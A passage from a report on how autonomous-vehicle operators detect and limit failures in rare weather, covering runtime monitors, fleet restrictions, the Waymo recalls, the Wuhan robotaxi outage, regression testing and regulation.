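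*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested how well novelty predicts mistakes by LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Novelty scored between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the features used. A monitor trained on examples of failure scored 0.78 using the network's internal features and 0.825 using only the finished lane map. Checking the output for oddities such as jagged or duplicated lanes therefore predicted mistakes better than looking inside the network.

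The method may work better for weather than for everyday mapping errors. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) took features from large general-purpose vision models and tested them on real images of fog, night, rain and snow, among other data. Discarding the inputs with the most unusual features notably improved the labelling of the rest. A general-purpose model may also preserve differences that a driving network has learned to filter out.

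### When several models agree and are all wrong

Another method is to run several models and treat disagreement as a warning. This should catch weather for which the training data leave the answer open, such as snow that half hides a parked car. Like voting among separately written programs, it fails when every model makes the same mistake. Suppose each model's estimate of the road's grip is

estimate = true grip + shared error + individual error

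The spread of the estimates depends only on the individual errors, so it can't be used to detect an error that all the models share. Suppose five models estimate the grip of the icy bridge at 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, when the true figure is 0.1. Their spread would be just as small without the shared error of 0.6.

Models trained on the same data tend to share errors because their training rewards the same answers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which concerns aerial and satellite images, explains that output layers with the same input features, labels and training goal can reach similar decisions even when they start from different random values. Its models also share most of their network, which makes them more alike, but separate networks can converge too. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural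 Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained models of another type agreed even on data that differed from their training data, where their errors grew. In driving, the labels are the most likely cause of shared errors. If every recording of a dark, shiny road is labelled "wet", changing the random starting values will not help any of the models learn to recognize ice.

In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simulated car changes lanes into a vehicle beside it, and the system's uncertainty does not rise before the collision. Xiong and colleagues tested a simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the predicted path of another road user. They applied it to one planner and to five at once. For the planner VAD, the AUROC was 0.72 with one planner and 0.70 with five. For another planner, UniAD, five did slightly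 better than one, a small gain for a lot of extra computing.

### Checking whether predictions come true

A car constantly predicts what will happen over the next few seconds, so it can soon compare each prediction with the outcome. One bad prediction means little, because people do unexpected things in any weather. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore accumulates evidence with a method called CUSUM:

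S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln[g(e)/f(e)])

Here e is the latest prediction error, f(e) is the probability of such an error in familiar conditions, and g(e) is its probability in unfamiliar ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total S passes a threshold. Suppose large errors make up 5% of errors in familiar weather and 50% in unfamiliar weather. Each large error adds ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.3, and each small one subtracts 0.64. With a threshold of 5, three large errors in a row raise an alarm and two do not. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central design choice.

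The method should catch weather that makes other road users slide, swerve or brake early. It would miss a vehicle that the detector never found, because the car made no prediction about it. It would also miss a flood that the car has not yet entered.

Comparing the car's predicted motion with its actual motion is the only one of these methods with a good chance of detecting clear ice. If the car brakes to slow at 2 metres per second squared but slows at only half that rate, the prediction was wrong, however ordinary the road looks. But this works only once the tyres are on the ice, and gentle braking wouldn't reveal it, because even ice allows a deceleration of almost 1 metre per second squared.

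### How well monitors predict failures

Four recent evaluations measured how often monitors warn of trouble and how often they raise false alarms. Xiong and colleagues used nuScenes, a set of real recordings, and counted a planned path as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated routes in several towns and weather conditions, and included traffic-rule violations among the failures. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, on a highway where other cars cut in and at an intersection. *BATON* (2026) used real drives with driver assistance and tried to predict when the driver would take over.

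| Evaluation | False alarms | Events caught | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, strict setting | One every 2 minutes | 34–54% of collision episodes | Not measured |
| Xiong and colleagues, loose setting | One every 30 seconds | 71–84% of collision episodes | Not measured |
| Liang and colleagues | 5% of safe frames | 50–73% of failures | Mean of 0.7–1.2 seconds, with misses as zero |
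| Cheng and colleagues, highway | Target of 5% of safe frames | 25 of 25 crashes | Median of 4.2 seconds |
| Cheng and colleagues, intersection | Target of 5% of safe frames | 98 of 99 crashes | Median of 2.8 seconds |
| *BATON* | One an hour | 28% of takeovers | Median of 3.0 seconds, the longest the test allowed |

The monitor caught all 25 crashes in the 75 highway runs, but a monitor that warned in every run would have done the same. The 37.3% precision that Cheng and colleagues report implies that the tested monitor raised alarms in 67 runs, including 42 of the 50 that ended safely.

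None of these evaluations is specifically about weather, so the monitors could do better or worse in fog. A taxi that stopped for a false alarm every 30 seconds or 2 minutes would be unusable. Xiong and colleagues say their 50 minutes of test driving is too short to measure a rate fit for real use, such as one false alarm an hour. At that rate, the best model in *BATON* missed 72% of the takeovers. But drivers take over for many harmless reasons, some of which may be impossible to foresee.

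### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 minute of driving in 10,000 is dangerous because of the weather. A monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the dangerous minutes and in 1% of the safe ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

P(danger | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

Of a million minutes of driving, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, or about one every 100 minutes.

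A response to such an alarm can still be worthwhile if it is cheap. Taylor and colleagues give a rule for object detectors that also works for alarms. If λ is the number of false alarms that are acceptable to avoid one miss, the car should respond when the probability of danger is at least

1/(1 + λ)

If an alarm is right 0.9% of the time, responding to it is worthwhile only if λ, the harm of a missed danger divided by the harm of a needless response, is about 105 or more. Slowing down for a minute might meet that condition, because a serious crash is far more than 105 times as bad as a short delay. Stopping in a fast lane might not, since the stop could cause a crash.

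A car could respond only after its monitor has raised an alarm in three consecutive minutes. If the monitor's errors in each minute are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is one in a million, and the monitor still catches 86% of dangers that last that long. About 99% of the alarms that trigger a response are then correct. But false alarms also persist, perhaps because of a harmless smear on the lens. If each has a 50% chance of continuing into the next minute, only about 3% of the alarms that trigger a response are correct.

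Cheng and colleagues tested a much shorter wait of three consecutive frames, or about 0.15 seconds. On the highway, with a strict threshold, this cut false alarms from 30 runs to 19 (inferred from the reported precision), but it also cut the number of crashes caught from 21 to 16. Waiting suits fog, which lasts for minutes, but is no use for a bridge that the car will reach in ten seconds.

A car could use the weather forecast to decide how to respond to an alarm. Suppose forecasts of freezing rain cover 1% of driving time and 90% of the dangerous minutes. During those hours, dangerous minutes rise from 1 in 10,000 to 90 in 10,000, and an alarm from the same monitor is right 46% of the time. The car could stop for an alarm during those hours and only slow down for one at other times. It would be less protected from the 10% of dangers that nobody forecast, such as the flood in Atlanta that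 arrived before any official warning.

**Using reports from other cars.** An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of danger by 95. One alarm at a bridge raises the probability of danger to 0.9%, a second from another car raises it to 47%, and a third raises it to 99%. These figures hold only if the cars' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they run the same software. If a shadow on the bridge sets off one monitor, it will probably set off the next. Shared errors are worse when they hide a danger, because ten cars that all mistake ice for water will send ten reassuring reports. A report that a car's wheels slipped is much better evidence, since it does not depend on how the software interpreted an image.

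### What the car should do after an alarm

The right response depends on how much time is left. The figures below are for a car travelling at 40 miles per hour, with gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared and a handover to a driver who needs 10 seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control.

| Response | Time needed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Slow gently to 15 miles per hour | 6 seconds | 69 metres |
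| Stop gently | 9 seconds | 80 metres |
| Brake hard to a stop on dry tarmac | 2.6 seconds | 23 metres |
| Brake hard to a stop on ice | 18 seconds | 163 metres |
| Hand over to a driver | 10 seconds | 179 metres |
| Avoid the bridge by a turn-off 500 metres before it | 28 seconds before the bridge | 500 metres |

According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier studies consider 0.5 to 3 seconds before impact an effective period for preventing a crash. That is about enough time to brake hard on dry tarmac, and even an imperfect monitor can help there. Xiong and colleagues had the simulated car brake to a standstill whenever their monitor gave a high risk of collision, and UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. They used scenarios designed to be dangerous, so the test gives little evidence of how much trouble false alarms would cause in ordinary driving.

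A car on ice needs 18 seconds of warning to come to a full stop, so a monitor that predicts a collision 3 seconds ahead cannot protect a taxi on the icy bridge. The taxi has to slow down before it reaches the bridge, based on a forecast or a report from another car.

Slowing down is usually the best first response because it shortens the car's stopping distance and does little harm if the alarm is false. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that reduce what the car attempts as it approaches its operating limits, before its driving becomes unsafe. A car in thickening fog might first slow down, then rule out overtaking, and finally look for a place to stop. But on a fast road, a car that slows much more than the traffic around it becomes a hazard, as the pile-up at Calhoun showed.

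A car needs a suitable place to stop, and it may have trouble finding one once it has lost its view of the road. Radar can detect the vehicle ahead in fog but may not show where the hard shoulder begins. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites research holding that a stopped car is not in a safe state if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The risk could easily be unacceptable when a car stops in a live lane in dense fog, and a stop that is harmless for one taxi may not be harmless if hundreds make it at once. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests measuring how often a manoeuvre that the system starts ends in a minimal risk condition. By that measure, the Waymo car that tried to pull over in Atlanta and ended up in a flooded car park would count as a failure.

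Rerouting can avoid the hazard altogether, but the warning has to come before the last turn-off, and the car needs reliable information about the other road. In freezing rain, the alternative route may also cross an icy bridge.

Handing over control works only if somebody is ready to drive. At 60 miles per hour, a driver who needs 10 seconds takes control 268 metres after the alarm, so the car should start slowing as soon as it raises the alarm. The Tesla warnings that came immediately before a crash left no time for the driver to take over or for the car to slow down. In a driverless taxi, remote staff may be able to help, but the car has to slow to a low speed or stop by itself while it waits for them.

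## How can an operator limit the harm once vehicles are on the road?

An operator can limit the harm by giving new software to a few cars first, keeping cars away from weather the software may mishandle, and stopping the fleet quickly when something goes wrong. The last two measures matter most for rare weather, because a trial on a few cars will usually end before the weather arrives. But stopping can also be dangerous, and robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan have jammed the streets by stopping where they were.

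### Running the new version silently

Before a new version of the driving software controls a car, an operator can test it in what engineers often call shadow mode. Both versions receive the same sensor data, but only the old one drives. The computer records what the new one would have done. Engineers then study the moments when the two differed, such as a junction where the old version waited and the new one would have pulled out.

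Running a new software version silently alongside the one driving the car puts nobody at risk, so the whole fleet can take part. If 400 taxis each drive 16 hours a day, two weeks give nearly 90,000 hours of comparison, but those hours cover only the weather of those two weeks. The comparison also misses any mistake that both versions make, such as mistaking ice for water.

The comparison is open-loop because the new version never controls the car. If the new version would have braked two seconds earlier for the bridge, engineers cannot tell from the recording whether the lorry behind would have braked in time. A few seconds later, the car is also somewhere the new version would not have taken it.

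### Twenty cars for two weeks

In a staged rollout, the operator next puts the version in a few cars, perhaps 20 of the 400, and extends it to the rest if those do well. In the earlier example of 45 minutes on icy bridges, limiting the version to 20 cars would cut the expected number of crashes from 9 to 0.45.

The rest of the fleet benefits only if the weather comes while the trial lasts. If a kind of weather visits a city at random, once every T weeks on average, the chance that a trial of t weeks meets it is

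1 − exp(−t/T)

Ice that comes once in two years has about a 1.9% chance of occurring during a two-week trial. Even if it comes, there is a 64% chance that none of the 20 cars crashes. If none crashes, engineers who look only at crashes would probably approve the version.

A trial can miss problems in common conditions too. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a software version dated 20 August 2025 that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses. Waymo deployed the version broadly in mid-September, and the first such event it knows of happened on 22 September. Roughly four weeks of limited use had not revealed the fault, although school buses are common. Waymo did not state how many cars had the version in those weeks, so the trial may have been very small.

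### Waiting for winter

An operator could run its trials in the season when the rare weather is likely, or spread them over several climates. Suppose the once-in-two-years storm always falls within a 13-week winter, and four of the company's cities get such storms independently.

| Trial | Chance of meeting at least one storm |
|---|---|
| Two weeks in summer, any number of cities | 0% |
| Two weeks in winter, one city | 7% |
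| Two weeks in winter, four cities | 26% |
| Whole winter, one city | 39% |
| Whole winter, four cities | 86% |

Both changes help a lot, especially together. But the last figure would be lower if the four cities were in the same region, because many storms would hit more than one of them. Spreading 20 cars over four cities also leaves only five in each, so a storm could easily pass without any of those cars crossing a frozen bridge.

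The main objection to testing a new version on a few cars through a winter before releasing it to the whole fleet is the delay. If the version would prevent one crash a month in ordinary traffic, holding it back for a whole winter would mean about three more crashes. An operator could avoid most of them by releasing the version to the whole fleet in June but keeping most cars off icy roads until a few had driven it through a winter. The operator could also avoid major updates between November and March, so that what it learned in the first storm still applied to the last.

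### Noticing trouble early

Once a version is in every car, the operator depends on fleet monitoring to find what the trial missed. How soon it finds a problem depends heavily on what it counts. On the icy bridges, where taxis make 10 crossings a minute and 2% of crossings end in a crash, the first crash comes after five minutes on average and the third after 15. If one crossing in five makes the wheels slip measurably, the third slip comes after a minute and a half on average.

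An alarm that sounds after three slips in ten minutes would be better than one that sounds only after a crash. If the fleet normally records one slip every two hours, at random, it would give a false alarm about once a month. False alarms would be more frequent in practice, because harmless slips also cluster on wet or frosty days. The operator could respond to an alarm by keeping its cars off the bridge where the slips happened, which would cause little disruption if the alarm was false.

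Waymo's filings show how quickly scattered events can become a cluster. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, according to the company's construction-zone filing to NHTSA. On 19 April, five cars did the same. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began meeting about these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

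The five events in Phoenix involved planned closures that the cars should have known about, while the cars in the Bay Area misjudged or failed to recognise what was in front of them. The first set of measures could have worked as intended and still not prevented the Bay Area errors. When one car in a fleet that shares software drives past a closure sign, the operator should ask how many others would do the same.

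### Hours for a restriction, weeks for a repair

A restriction can take effect long before a repair. Waymo's recall filings give the dates for three faults.

| Fault and starting date | First restriction | First cars get new software | All cars have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 22 September 2025 | None described | 44 days | 56 days |
| Freeway construction zones, 18 May 2026 | Next day | 29 days | 42 days |
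| Flooded fast roads, 20 April 2026 | Same day | No date in the filing | No date in the filing |

Rolling the fleet back to an older software version would be quicker than writing a fix, but it would only help if the older version handles the weather in question. It would also bring back any faults the update had fixed. If no version handles that weather, the operator can do little on the day except keep cars away from it.

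A weather restriction limits when and where vehicles can drive. Waymo told NHTSA that the weather rules and map changes it made after the San Antonio flood modified the system's approved scope of operation. These changes narrowed the operating limits. The company also told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather, and that it was limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur.

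A simple rule of this kind would close a stretch of road when

R > k

where R is the rain of the past hour plus the rain forecast for the next, and k is a threshold for that stretch. An engineer could set k at 15 millimetres for an underpass, 25 for a road beside a creek and 60 for a street on a hill. The map supplies the low points, the forecast gives hours of notice, and rain gauges correct the forecast. Gauges in creeks measure the water itself. A car's own sensors can override all of these if they detect water on the road.

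An operator can set a low threshold for closing roads where a detour is easy. Closing ten underpasses delays passengers by a few minutes each, so the operator can reasonably do it for many storms that turn out to be harmless. Pausing service across a whole city cancels every trip, which creates pressure to wait until the danger is obvious.

### How a flash flood gets past the rule

These rules fail in local flash floods, which are small and fast. Suppose rain falls at 60 millimetres per hour on a hectare of paved ground that drains into an underpass. That delivers 10 cubic metres of water a minute. If the drain removes half of it and the low part of the road covers 500 square metres, the water rises by one centimetre a minute and reaches 15 centimetres in 15 minutes. If leaves block the drain, the water reaches that depth in half the time.

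A storm cell can be only a few kilometres wide, so a rain gauge across town may stay dry. A citywide forecast may correctly predict moderate average rainfall while one district gets several times as much. A creek gauge can also miss the flood, since an underpass can fill while the creek is still low. An operator that refreshes its weather data every 15 minutes might learn about the rain only after the road is impassable. Official warnings can come even later, as in Atlanta, where flooding preceded the warning.

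An operator can use one car's detections to protect the rest of the fleet. If the first car to detect deep water closes that stretch of road to the others, only one car needs to encounter the flood. This could have helped even with the San Antonio defect, because that car did detect potentially impassable water. Closing the road after any such detection would have protected a second car, even without a fix to the first car's planning. This approach would not protect the first car, and it would not work on clear ice, which the cars may all fail to detect.

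### Three stops in the road

When restrictions fail or come too late, the operator has to stop cars that are already driving. Many robotaxis stopped at about the same time in three well-known cases, only one of which was due to weather.

| | San Francisco, April 2023 | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to weather? | Yes, dense fog | No, a power cut | No, a system failure |
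| Cars stopped | Five | Many, with no published count | About 80 to more than 100 |
| Effect on the road | Blocked a residential street briefly | Blocked junctions during citywide gridlock | Blocked main roads, with some rear-end crashes |
| Consequence | Waymo planned software changes | Waymo paused service and changed its software | About four months without service, and a freeze on new permits in China |

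The fog case was the mildest. At about 6 a.m. on Tuesday 11 April 2023, several Waymo cars pulled over in dense fog, according to Reuters' *Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog* (2023). They left as it began to clear. InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog* reports five cars, one of which straddled the centre of the road. Stopping for fog was reasonable, but the cars did it badly, so Waymo was right to plan updates for both fog and parking.

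The power cut of 20 December 2025 began with a substation fire and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars responded. They treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

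The 7,000 crossings show that the driving software could often handle the condition. It is hard to judge how often it could not without knowing how many cars stopped or how long they waited. Police were also directing traffic by hand at some junctions, a separate difficulty. Reuters reported that Waymo filed a recall over manual traffic control in November 2026, after a collision in which one of its cars followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer.

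### Wuhan

The stop in Wuhan was larger and lasted longer. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, halted on main roads across the city. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), which puts the local fleet at more than 1,000 cars. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a video in which a traffic officer said that at least 100 cars stopped. A hundred cars would be no more than about a tenth of the fleet. Police reported no injuries.

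One passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that customer service did not answer his calls and that, after about half an hour, an automated message gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. According to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, another passenger was cut off each time she or he pressed the emergency button and had to call the hotline more than 20 times to reach anyone.

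Police attributed the stop to a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's back-end system and that the driving software was a less likely cause. A later article on the same Chinese site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states the loss of contact as fact and adds that it triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy of stopping where they were. It puts the number of cars at 80 to 100. The explanation is plausible, but Baidu had not publicly confirmed a cause when these reports appeared.

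After the outage, Baidu stopped taking passengers in Wuhan on 1 April, and by 3 August it had resumed in three districts. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* cites unnamed sources who said Chinese regulators had also suspended new licences for driverless vehicles. That meant Baidu's rivals could not expand their fleets either. The outage caused no reported injuries, but it set back the company and its industry more than many crashes would have. An operator that knows this may hesitate to halt its cars even when roads are icy.

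If Zhu is right, Wuhan also shows a trade-off in making the cars depend on the operator. A constant link lets staff restrict or halt the fleet within minutes. But if the cars can't drive sensibly without the link, losing it stops many of them at once, and testing in ice or fog would not reveal this weakness.

### When every car asks for help at once

Remote staff have the same problem as a hospital in a pile-up, since an operator plans for an average day and the calls all come on a bad one. Suppose a fleet has N cars, staff can answer c requests a minute, and a car drives for Z minutes between an answer and its next question. Each car repeats a cycle of driving for Z minutes and then standing for W minutes until it gets an answer, so the fleet makes N/(Z + W) requests a minute. When the staff are fully occupied, that number equals c, which gives

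W = N/c − Z

If a fleet has 400 cars and 20 staff who need two minutes for each request, the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request once an hour, the fleet sends about 6.5 a minute, and cars get an answer quickly. In a storm or a power cut, each car sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can then answer each car only once every 400/10 = 40 minutes, so each car drives for 10 minutes and waits for 30. At any moment, about 300 of the 400 cars are standing still.

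The operator would need about 67 people on duty to keep up, more than three times its usual number. Having the cars send fewer requests is much cheaper. Waymo took this approach after the power cut, giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It acknowledged that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and needed refining for its current scale.

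Freeing a stuck car takes much longer than answering a question. In the November flood in San Francisco, moving one car took half an hour. At that rate, 20 people could free 40 cars an hour and would need ten hours to free 400 taxis stuck on icy roads.

The queue can also become harder to clear as it grows. Some robotaxis in the power cut were blocking other robotaxis, according to a post from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may have to move one car before another can leave, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Ten cars in a row at a flooded junction should be assigned to one person who can see them all and decide which goes first.

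### Where the cars should go

The simplest halt command stops every car immediately, which can cause the kind of harm seen in Wuhan. Under a better plan, the operator first stops offering new trips. Empty cars then leave the dangerous roads and park, while cars with passengers take them to the nearest safe place to get out. The cars return to their depots once the roads are safe enough.

During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. The waves are necessary because a depot can take only so many cars at a time. If two depots each admit one car a minute, 400 cars need 200 minutes, and most of them have to wait somewhere else. An operator therefore needs to identify parking places in advance, with room for nearly the whole fleet and away from junctions, fire stations and low ground.

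The list of stopping places has to suit the hazard. A car park beside a creek is a good place to stop in fog but dangerous in a flood. On ice, driving to a distant depot means crossing more bridges, so the nearest flat side street is usually better. A taxi already on a frozen bridge should drive slowly off it before stopping, if it can.

Each car should also keep the list on board, because a storm can knock out the power and the phone masts that carry the command. A car that loses contact could then drive to a listed place by itself. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would require cars to handle a lost connection themselves instead of relying on remote staff, according to 凤凰网.

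Planning with the city helps as well. The mayor of San Francisco told residents that his office had talked with Waymo for several days before the company paused service on 23 November, the Los Angeles Times reported. Early warning made that pause easy. An operator can rarely prepare like that for a cloudburst over one district, but it can halt service in that district alone, which also limits the disruption if the alarm turns out to be false.

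### Cars that belong to other people

Waymo can act quickly because it owns its cars. When it restricted the fleet after the San Antonio flood, it didn't have to notify other owners. It also has every car's records, so it can look for problems without waiting for customers to complain.

A maker whose cars belong to private owners has less control. Some repairs still need a workshop. In Ford's 2024 recall of Maverick pickups whose rear-view camera image could freeze, dealers updated the software, and in October 2026 NHTSA opened a query after five owners complained that the image still froze. The fault is unrelated to self-driving, but it shows how slowly evidence of a failed fix can arrive. An over-the-air update avoids the workshop, but a car may be in a garage without a signal, or its owner may postpone the installation. If 95% of 3.2 million cars have the update after a month, 160,000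 still do not.

A carmaker cannot send privately owned cars to a depot, but it can block its driver-assistance system in a region with dense fog. Owners may then go on driving by hand. The carmaker should block new activations and give drivers already using the system a long warning, because switching it off suddenly would hand control in fog to a driver who may not be ready. The carmaker's task is easier in one respect, because every car has a driver and turning off the software need not leave thousands of vehicles stopped in the road.

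A carmaker could also restrict use by weather, by preventing the system from activating on a stretch of motorway with a fog warning. Owners would dislike this, particularly if they had paid for a system advertised for all conditions. A robotaxi company faces similar complaints from passengers, but it doesn't have to persuade them to accept the restriction.

### The school-bus fix

Once the cars are safe, the operator still has to repair the software. Waymo's school-bus recall is the best test so far of whether an over-the-air update is enough to solve a problem, because the cars encounter school buses often and people outside the company record the results.

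The fault came from an interaction between two parts of the system. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and this feature had long been harmless near school buses. The August 2025 version improved how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, but the software could now classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

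Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring, without a police citation. In October, engineers investigating a rising rate of such events identified the cause. Waymo validated a fix and released it in stages between 5 and 17 November. In the new software, the need to avoid blocking others no longer outweighs staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 citations but no collisions to the fault.

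The violations continued after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, and Austin's school district issued a 20th citation, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The district also reported an incident on 1 December involving a bus that was loading children, according to a Reuters article on the AI Incident Database. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the remedy because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

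The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards may be several times as long. If there were 20 incidents in the 8 weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by 60%. However, a complete fix would have left almost none. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Part of that period was the summer holiday, but if the improvement is real, it probably came from changes made after the fix.

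One of the later incidents had a different cause. In clear weather on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a query on whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. This is the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to Waymo, but its car was the first vehicle to stop and would have been right to stay stopped.

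The November fix could not have prevented that, because the software had already stopped the car. Nor would such a fix prevent an error if a taxi stopped at an icy bridge and a remote agent, seeing a shiny road on a screen, replied that it was only wet. The agent would have even less time to look on a morning when hundreds of cars were requesting help.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply. According to the district, Waymo refused. School hours are far more predictable than flash floods, so the restriction would have been easy to apply, though it would have taken cars off the road at busy times every school day. Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. That comparison helps show whether the cars were worse than people, but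 a restriction near schools would have reduced the danger while the company found out whether its fix worked.

### What regression tests check

A regression test checks that a new version of the driving software still does what the old one did correctly. Engineers keep a library of recorded and simulated scenes, run both versions on all of them, and examine each scene that the old version passed and the new one fails. When they find a new fault, they add the scene where it occurred, along with variations, to the library so that later tests will catch the fault if it returns.

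An update can raise the total test score while making the cars worse in one kind of weather. Suppose the old version passes 9,750 of 10,000 scenes and the new one passes 9,800. The new version may pass 120 scenes that the old one failed and fail 70 that the old one passed. If most of those 70 are in fog, the update has replaced one weather weakness with another. Engineers should therefore compare the versions scene by scene and check each kind of weather separately.

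A test must also run for long enough. A school-bus test that ended once the car had stopped would have passed Waymo's August version, because the cars went wrong when they started moving again. Tests also need to be repeated, because some failures happen only occasionally. If an update makes a car fail in 1% of attempts at a scene, one run will almost certainly pass, and by the rule of three it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the failure.

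Silent running could have helped here, because the older version would have stayed behind the bus while the newer one planned to leave. Waymo's filing does not mention whether the company compared the versions this way.

One possible fix for the icy bridge is to slow down whenever the road looks wet and the air is close to freezing. But on many winter mornings the road is only wet, and a taxi that drops from 40 miles per hour to 15 in front of a lorry may be hit from behind. A regression test should therefore cover those mornings and include following traffic, with some drivers who see no reason to slow down.

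Even if a fix passes every test, the operator still has to confirm it on real ice. The fix would have to work in five ice storms in a row to rule out, at the usual 5% threshold, that it still fails in half of them. That takes ten years in one city with an ice storm every two years, or two and a half years across four such cities, provided that later updates don't change the fix. Until then, the operator has good reason to keep the weather restriction for most of the fleet and let only a few closely monitored cars onto the bridges.

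## What do regulators require before and after release?

Most regimes require a company to describe, before release, the weather its cars can drive in and what they do when conditions get worse. Outside checks on that description vary widely in rigor, and US federal law requires none before the cars are on the road. None of these regimes is known to include a set test on clear ice or in flood water.

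| Regime | Must the company show before release that its software handles or avoids rare weather? | Who checks? | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No | The company certifies its own vehicles | In force |
| California | It must describe its weather limits and how the car reacts to them | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), mainly from the company's documents | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in |
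| European Union | Yes, for the operating limits it declares | A national approval authority and its technical experts | In force since 2022 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, through an audit and a safety case | A national approval authority | Not in force before the end of January 2027 |
| Great Britain | Yes, for the places and circumstances in the authorisation | The government | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 |
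| China | Yes, within a pilot scheme | National ministries and city governments | Pilot running, national standard in draft in mid-2026 |

### Self-certification in the United States

A manufacturer in the US declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. It can then put the vehicle on the road without government approval. None of the standards tests how driving software performs in different weather.

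Tesla itself certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, before beginning commercial service with a small number of the cars in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026). In the audit, which does not concern weather, NHTSA will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some standards do not apply to such a car.

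NHTSA's main powers apply after release. Companies must report certain crashes, and the agency can demand data and investigate a suspected defect, as it is doing with Tesla. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days and then fix the defect free of charge. This process works well for a fault that causes scattered crashes. But the agency may not learn of a fault that appears only in rare weather until after a storm, because there would be no earlier crashes to report.

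Federal practice could change. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited public comments on a UN text that would require companies to document a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. In October, NHTSA also gave a UN working group an outline of possible chapters on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The outline has a chapter on work zones but none on weather, which could come under validation or driving competence.

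### California's permits

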